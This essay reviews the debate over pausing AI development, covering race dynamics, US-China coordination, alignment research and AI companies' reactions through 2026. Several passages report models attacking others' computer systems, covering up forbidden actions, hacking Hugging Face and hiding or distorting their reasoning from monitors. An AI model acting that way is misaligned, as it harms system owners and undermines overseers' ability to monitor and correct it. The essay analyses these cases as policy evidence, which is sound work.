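The history supports Grace more than the commenter expected. The Americans and British were racing Germany to build the bomb, but according to *Are you really in a race?*, a post on the EA Forum, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all lacked a serious nuclear weapons program during the war. Germany considered a crash program and decided against it, partly because its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and partly because it needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

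The case is a warning for both sides of the argument. It shows that people can wrongly believe they are in a race and suffer badly for the mistake, but also that the mistaken belief is enough to make them race. The physicists had one advantage that AI developers lack, since they could calculate beforehand that the atmosphere was very unlikely to catch fire.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for checkers, it isn't a chess tournament. Grace's main image is rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, when the horses may be full of enemy soldiers. A city doesn't have a good reason to join in just because others are doing it.

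The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing huge risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments assume that racing is in the racers' interest. If it isn't, someone might persuade the racers to stop. But a rival who races by mistake is as dangerous as one who races for good reasons, so a country deciding what to do this year has to plan for what its rivals actually do.

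Five days later, in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asked what stops the people in charge from agreeing to pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies, and all say AI is a huge danger. Grace doubted they would fail if they decided together to stop. China's leader would have to agree too, and Grace asked whether the problem was that none of them had his phone number.

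The post is right that people this powerful could try harder. However, it leaves out too much to show that coordination is easy. Four executives can bind four companies, but any agreement must also hold for their competitors, their successors and at least two governments.

### Whether anyone wants a unilateral pause

In Scott Alexander's mock debate *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement with China, and the opponent keeps replying that America can't pause on its own. Alexander says almost nobody wants America to pause alone. The campaign group Pause AI asks for an international treaty that China signs. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent protest, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China and then the rest of the world.

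Alexander is right about the main proposals, but there are exceptions to "almost nobody". In the 2023 interview, Grace floated a "wild proposal" that America slow down a lot by itself. Grace reasoned that such a sacrifice would be a believable sign that Americans really thought AI was dangerous, whereas a negotiated deal still suggests that both sides would gain by rushing ahead. On the payoffs in Grace's table, the signal would work if it convinced China that the risk of doom was above 45 percent. If China still thought the risk was 10 percent, it would expect to gain 7 by building alone after an American halt.

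Some readers complained that the dialogue was a strawman. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that good objections to a pause existed, and that the real debate had mostly failed to reach them. The commenters on Astral Codex Ten reached several:

- *China would catch up during the pause.* China is behind in chips, which gives it a reason to agree now. But unless the pause also covers chip factories and chip research, China can use the time to close the gap.
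- *China would cheat.* Even if America caught the cheating quickly, it might find that most of its lead was gone.
- *Both governments would cheat.* Each might care more about its own secret program than about stopping the other's, and so agree to weak inspections on purpose.
- *Supporters might pause anyway.* If China refused, some readers suspected that campaigners would want America to stop regardless.

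The first objection is the easiest to answer because a limit on chip production would reduce both China's opportunity to catch up and the overhang. But including this limit would make the agreement much harder to negotiate. Cheating is a more serious problem. One commenter imagined China secretly training AI using a small share of every smartphone's battery, but others replied that training needs chips with large memories and very fast connections. That would help inspectors, since large datacenters are easier to find than software on phones.

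If both governments cheated, progress would probably still slow, because secret programs can't sell their models or learn from millions of users. But outside safety researchers could study only the old public models while the governments developed the dangerous ones in secret. The slowdown wouldn't be worth that loss, so a good agreement requires reliable inspection.

### The American lead in December 2026

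The best Chinese models trail the strongest public American ones by some months, and the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released. With a lead this short, Chinese developers could easily catch up during an American pause of a year or more if they kept their present pace.

Chinese developers may not keep up their current pace if American export controls continue to limit their supply of advanced chips. That would give American developers more room to slow down without falling behind, but export controls don't require anyone to use that room for safety.

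It also isn't clear that China is the less careful country. In the 2023 interview, Grace said that China didn't appear to be doing its best to beat America in an AI race. Krueger, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, though it says outsiders can't easily interpret this. All this suggests that Chinese leaders might listen to a proposal, but it is much weaker evidence that a Chinese company would hold back a model it couldn't align.

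## The objections about safety research and relations with AI companies

A pause would do little good if safety researchers couldn't use the time, even if every country honored it. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay, a user named Mauricio suggested aiming instead to lay the groundwork for slowing down later, when extra time matters most. Mauricio guessed that a year with fairly advanced AI to study would be perhaps ten times as useful to researchers as a year with the AI of 2022, because they could test their ideas properly and would know better which kinds of system they were dealing with. Mauricio also expected slowing down to be much easier later, since more of the people who matter would support it after clear demonstrations of danger.

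By this estimate, a two-year delay in 2022 would have been worth about ten weeks of delay later. That would be a terrible trade if slowing early used up the chance to slow later, but otherwise the ten weeks would be a bonus. Grace had called this limited supply of delay a "slowing budget".

By Mauricio's numbers, two years of early delay are worth a fifth as much as a one-year pause near the end, so they do net harm only if they cut the chance of getting that later pause by more than 20 percentage points. One commenter on a later post by Grace felt about 50-50 on whether pausing early makes another pause more or less likely. If the possible increase and decrease are about the same size, they cancel out on average, and the early research is still worth having.

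Whether there is a budget for slowing depends on who is slowing. Another commenter on the same post said that a pause is usually limited by the lead over developers who carry on. If a company is six months ahead and stops for two months now, it has only four months left for a later pause. But a pause that binds all the leading developers doesn't use up anybody's lead. Mauricio's argument is therefore strong against unilateral slowing but fairly weak against mutual slowing.

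Mauricio anticipated the counterargument that some research has to happen in sequence, because people need time to discard a bad theory and come up with a better one. On this view, a rush of experiments at the end can't replace those years. Mauricio replied that people abandon bad theories as evidence accumulates, and most of the evidence comes late. That seems right for work such as testing monitors on real models, but less so for working out what it would mean for an AI to have acceptable goals.

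Rohin Shah's remaining reason for doubting the value of slowing AI was that people could put the same effort into alignment. A LessWrong commenter compared the two directly, arguing that doubling the speed of safety research produces as much of it before dangerous AI arrives as halving the speed of capabilities progress would. The commenter concluded that anyone with limited resources should choose whichever takes fewer of them. The comparison leaves out research that can't be hurried and other uses of the extra time, such as reaching agreements between governments. Doing both would also yield four times as much research, because the effects multiply. Shah's point is a good reason for a talented alignment researcher not to become a lobbyist, but it applies much less to a diplomat or a lawyer, who wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research.

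### Whether alignment research needs more capable models

Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 EA Forum essay that alignment improves through feedback, as researchers watch a system misbehave, change something and look again. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align pretty well. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments, and Belrose thought little of that work held up.

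That history shows that theory without experiments went badly, but it is a poor guide to how a pause would go. Researchers would still have every model built before the pause, whereas in 2019 they had no capable language models.

Still, later events support much of what Belrose said about feedback. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One example is monitoring a model's written chain of thought, which became possible only once companies had built reasoning models, so a pause in 2023 would have delayed it.

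Stronger models can also do some of the safety research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

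This is the best evidence for Mauricio's factor of ten, but the task had a clear numerical score, and most alignment work doesn't. The same article reports that Claude models sped up a small AI training program about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. If AI helps capabilities research as much as it helps safety research, a late year without a pause brings more danger along with more safety work. The gain comes from having advanced models while capabilities are not advancing.

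Meanwhile, models have become harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from trying to fully understand their mechanisms to work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had already described a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

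Lindsey's update counts both for and against Belrose's argument. The team now investigates real cases in which models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and nobody could have studied those cases on GPT-4. But Belrose also argued that neural networks are "white boxes", since researchers can read and change every number inside them, and that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to do harm. Being able to read every number has not been enough to understand the model. Pachocki also warns that training a well-behaved model hard enough on difficult goals can teach it to distort its good-sounding thoughts to reach those goals. Stronger models have clearly made some safety research more productive, but they have also created more problems for researchers to study.

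Belrose also worried that governments would make safety researchers seek approval for work that might advance capabilities as well, slowing them much as the Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. Grace can't easily dismiss this, because she used the same agency to show how well regulation slows things. A rule that only stopped companies from training more capable models would not affect most safety work, but problems would arise with methods such as RLHF, which serve both safety and capabilities.

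### Pausing now or at the last moment

Grace's 2022 essay disputed the claim that a short delay is worthless, partly by arguing that one year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years. People would need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Very few of those people work on AI safety, which weakens the argument, though many more might if the public became frightened. Grace also doubted that a delay would be so short, because societies have held back other technologies for a long time.

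By the summer of 2026, many people agreed with Grace that AI should pause at some point, but not yet. Grace replied to them in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) with four claims:

- Nobody can stop AI development at the exact second they decide to, so it will keep moving into danger while they pull the brakes.
- A pause now would make another one more likely, because people would have built the machinery and would know that it could be done.
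- The public largely dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions control it.
- Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, and waiting until everyone is sure of it means starting far too late.

Some commenters used Covid to challenge the second claim. Governments had gained practice at fighting a pandemic, they argued, but their measures had also created an organized opposition, so it wasn't obvious that the world was better prepared. Others answered that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while a halt to AI research would barely affect most people. That difference is real, but it would shrink if a pause hurt the stock market. The Covid example still shows that practice helps only if people afterwards think the first attempt was worth it.

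The US government had just held up new models from Anthropic and OpenAI at short notice, which counts against the first claim. One commenter thought that telling the big American companies to stop would achieve 80 percent of a proper pause, and that the details could follow. But the government had restricted releases, not development. Another commenter judged such restrictions roughly neutral for safety, because they only slightly reduce the incentive to build new models and leave outsiders much less able to examine them. An international pause would also need negotiations, and probably a second round after the first one failed. Governments can act fast in an emergency, but Grace is right that they can't arrange inspections in China at short notice.

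Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, added reasons to expect a late pause to be harder. Dickens defines human-level AI as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such a system would be worth so much money that companies would fight hard against a pause. It would also speed up capabilities research, probably more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do what used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to catch secret projects. Plans made today might also fail in the upheaval that such AI would cause.

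Dickens also doubts that careful companies will use their lead to work on safety at the last minute. They would have to weigh a certain loss of profits from pausing against the possibility that continuing would kill everyone, and Dickens doubts that anyone could do so rationally under that pressure. A case from August 2026 suggests that a rule adopted in advance can help. OpenAI paused some of its development for two weeks, its first such pause over safety, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that an internal policy had committed it to stop once a model crossed a certain threshold. But a two-week pause sacrifices little, so this case hardly shows what a company would do if stopping meant losing its lead.

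Dickens himself counters that AI might take so many jobs that the public would demand a pause. Mauricio's prediction about warnings has already partly come true. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes the hack as ending a period of optimism among researchers and making a slowdown seem likely.

In a sense, we have reached the "later" in Mauricio's argument, since researchers now have advanced systems to study and the warnings have gained support. By 2026, this 2022 argument against slowing AI has become a fairly good argument for a mutual pause, unless the next few generations of models would bring a similar increase in what researchers can learn. Nobody can know that beforehand, and people can give the same reason for waiting every year.

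In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a much longer delay, with no superintelligence until 2040. That would allow time for research that has to happen in sequence, and the choice between an early and a late year would matter far less. It would also require an agreement that lasts more than a decade. A commenter on Grace's 2026 post argued that any such pause could become permanent, because an agency created to prevent a technology never has a reason to permit it.

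### Whether slowing AI makes enemies

Steven Byrnes expected a push for regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He expected it would also make AI researchers see safety researchers as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Eliezer Yudkowsky also worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top companies. A LessWrong commenter argued that slowing progress makes an enemy of the entire AI industry, while speeding up safety research doesn't. Another user asked what this enemy would actually do if people protested outside DeepMind's headquarters, and whether intelligence agencies would have the protesters arrested or pay reporters to write mean articles about them.

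Grace disputes that pushing for caution means "defecting" against AI researchers. Many of them share the concern, and about half of those in Grace's survey were more pessimistic than Grace, so pushing for caution is cooperating with a large part of the field. Grace also argues that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to slow down violates no such right. If safety advocates fear retaliation, Grace thinks they should say "we might get punished" rather than "we shouldn't defect". Grace adds that talk of betrayal can make people feel betrayed, just as describing every evening with friends as cheating on a partner will end up hurting the partner.

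Grace also asks who "we" are. Even if people in the AI safety community owed the companies loyalty, she argues, most people are outside that community and have just as much at stake.

This answers the moral charge, but Byrnes was making a prediction. If a company cuts its safety team or denies outside researchers access to its models, the damage is the same whether or not the company had a right to feel betrayed. An angry executive also may not check which campaigners belong to which community.

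### How the companies reacted

People protested outside DeepMind, including with a hunger strike. Some months later, at Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. He answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). A protest organizer who commented on Grace's 2026 post credits the hunger strike with prompting the question, which is plausible but hard to check.

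Hassabis also told a Davos audience that a slightly slower pace might be good, though it would require coordination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, when the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if America stopped selling them chips, the matter would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

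More companies and employees moved the same way over the following months:

- In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It added that stopping alone would accomplish much less.
- About a week later, Sam Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.
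- In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the companies could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.
- Also in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI, should it become necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories.
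- In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

This is close to the opposite of what Byrnes predicted. Going fast may now even drive researchers away. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its pause. That is one outsider's opinion, but the company had recently lost several senior people who worked on safety and ethics.

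Expressing support for a slowdown takes little commitment, however, when that support depends on everybody else acting first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Amodei and Hassabis had also worried about AI risk for many years, so their sympathy is weak evidence of how a hostile executive would react.

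Companies have also fought people who wanted to regulate them. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofit critics, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's AI safety law. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, its opponent in a lawsuit, was behind them. The same year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million. The fund targeted Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York.

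These fights were about binding rules, where Byrnes expected trouble, though neither law would have paused AI. There seems to be no documented case of a company cutting safety researchers off from its models because they argued for slowing down. So the alliance that Scott Alexander feared for in 2022 has survived much open campaigning, though it might not survive a law that stopped a company from training its next model.

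### The cost of other allies

Campaigners can make up for hostile AI companies by finding allies elsewhere, but they may use bad arguments to win them. A LessWrong user who had read an early draft of Grace's essay later reviewed it as one of the most important posts of 2022, and thought it had probably made slowing AI a much more common goal. But the reviewer had also seen people pursue that goal with arguments they shouldn't accept. The reviewer wrote that technology has been the main force behind humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually good reason. The complaints that win support against AI are mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romance. Someone who accepts those as reasons to stop AI would also have to oppose a huge share of past progress.

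The reviewer felt the temptation, but thought alliances with people who hold these complaints were probably still worthwhile. The difficulty was keeping their beliefs separate from one's own.

That temptation has grown along with the movement. The coalition behind a July 2026 march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google consisted mostly of AI safety groups but included the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Dickens hopes that unemployment will create the political will for a pause. It might, but if people supported the pause to protect jobs, governments could end it before AI was safe by compensating workers, or keep it long after researchers had solved alignment because jobs would still be at risk.
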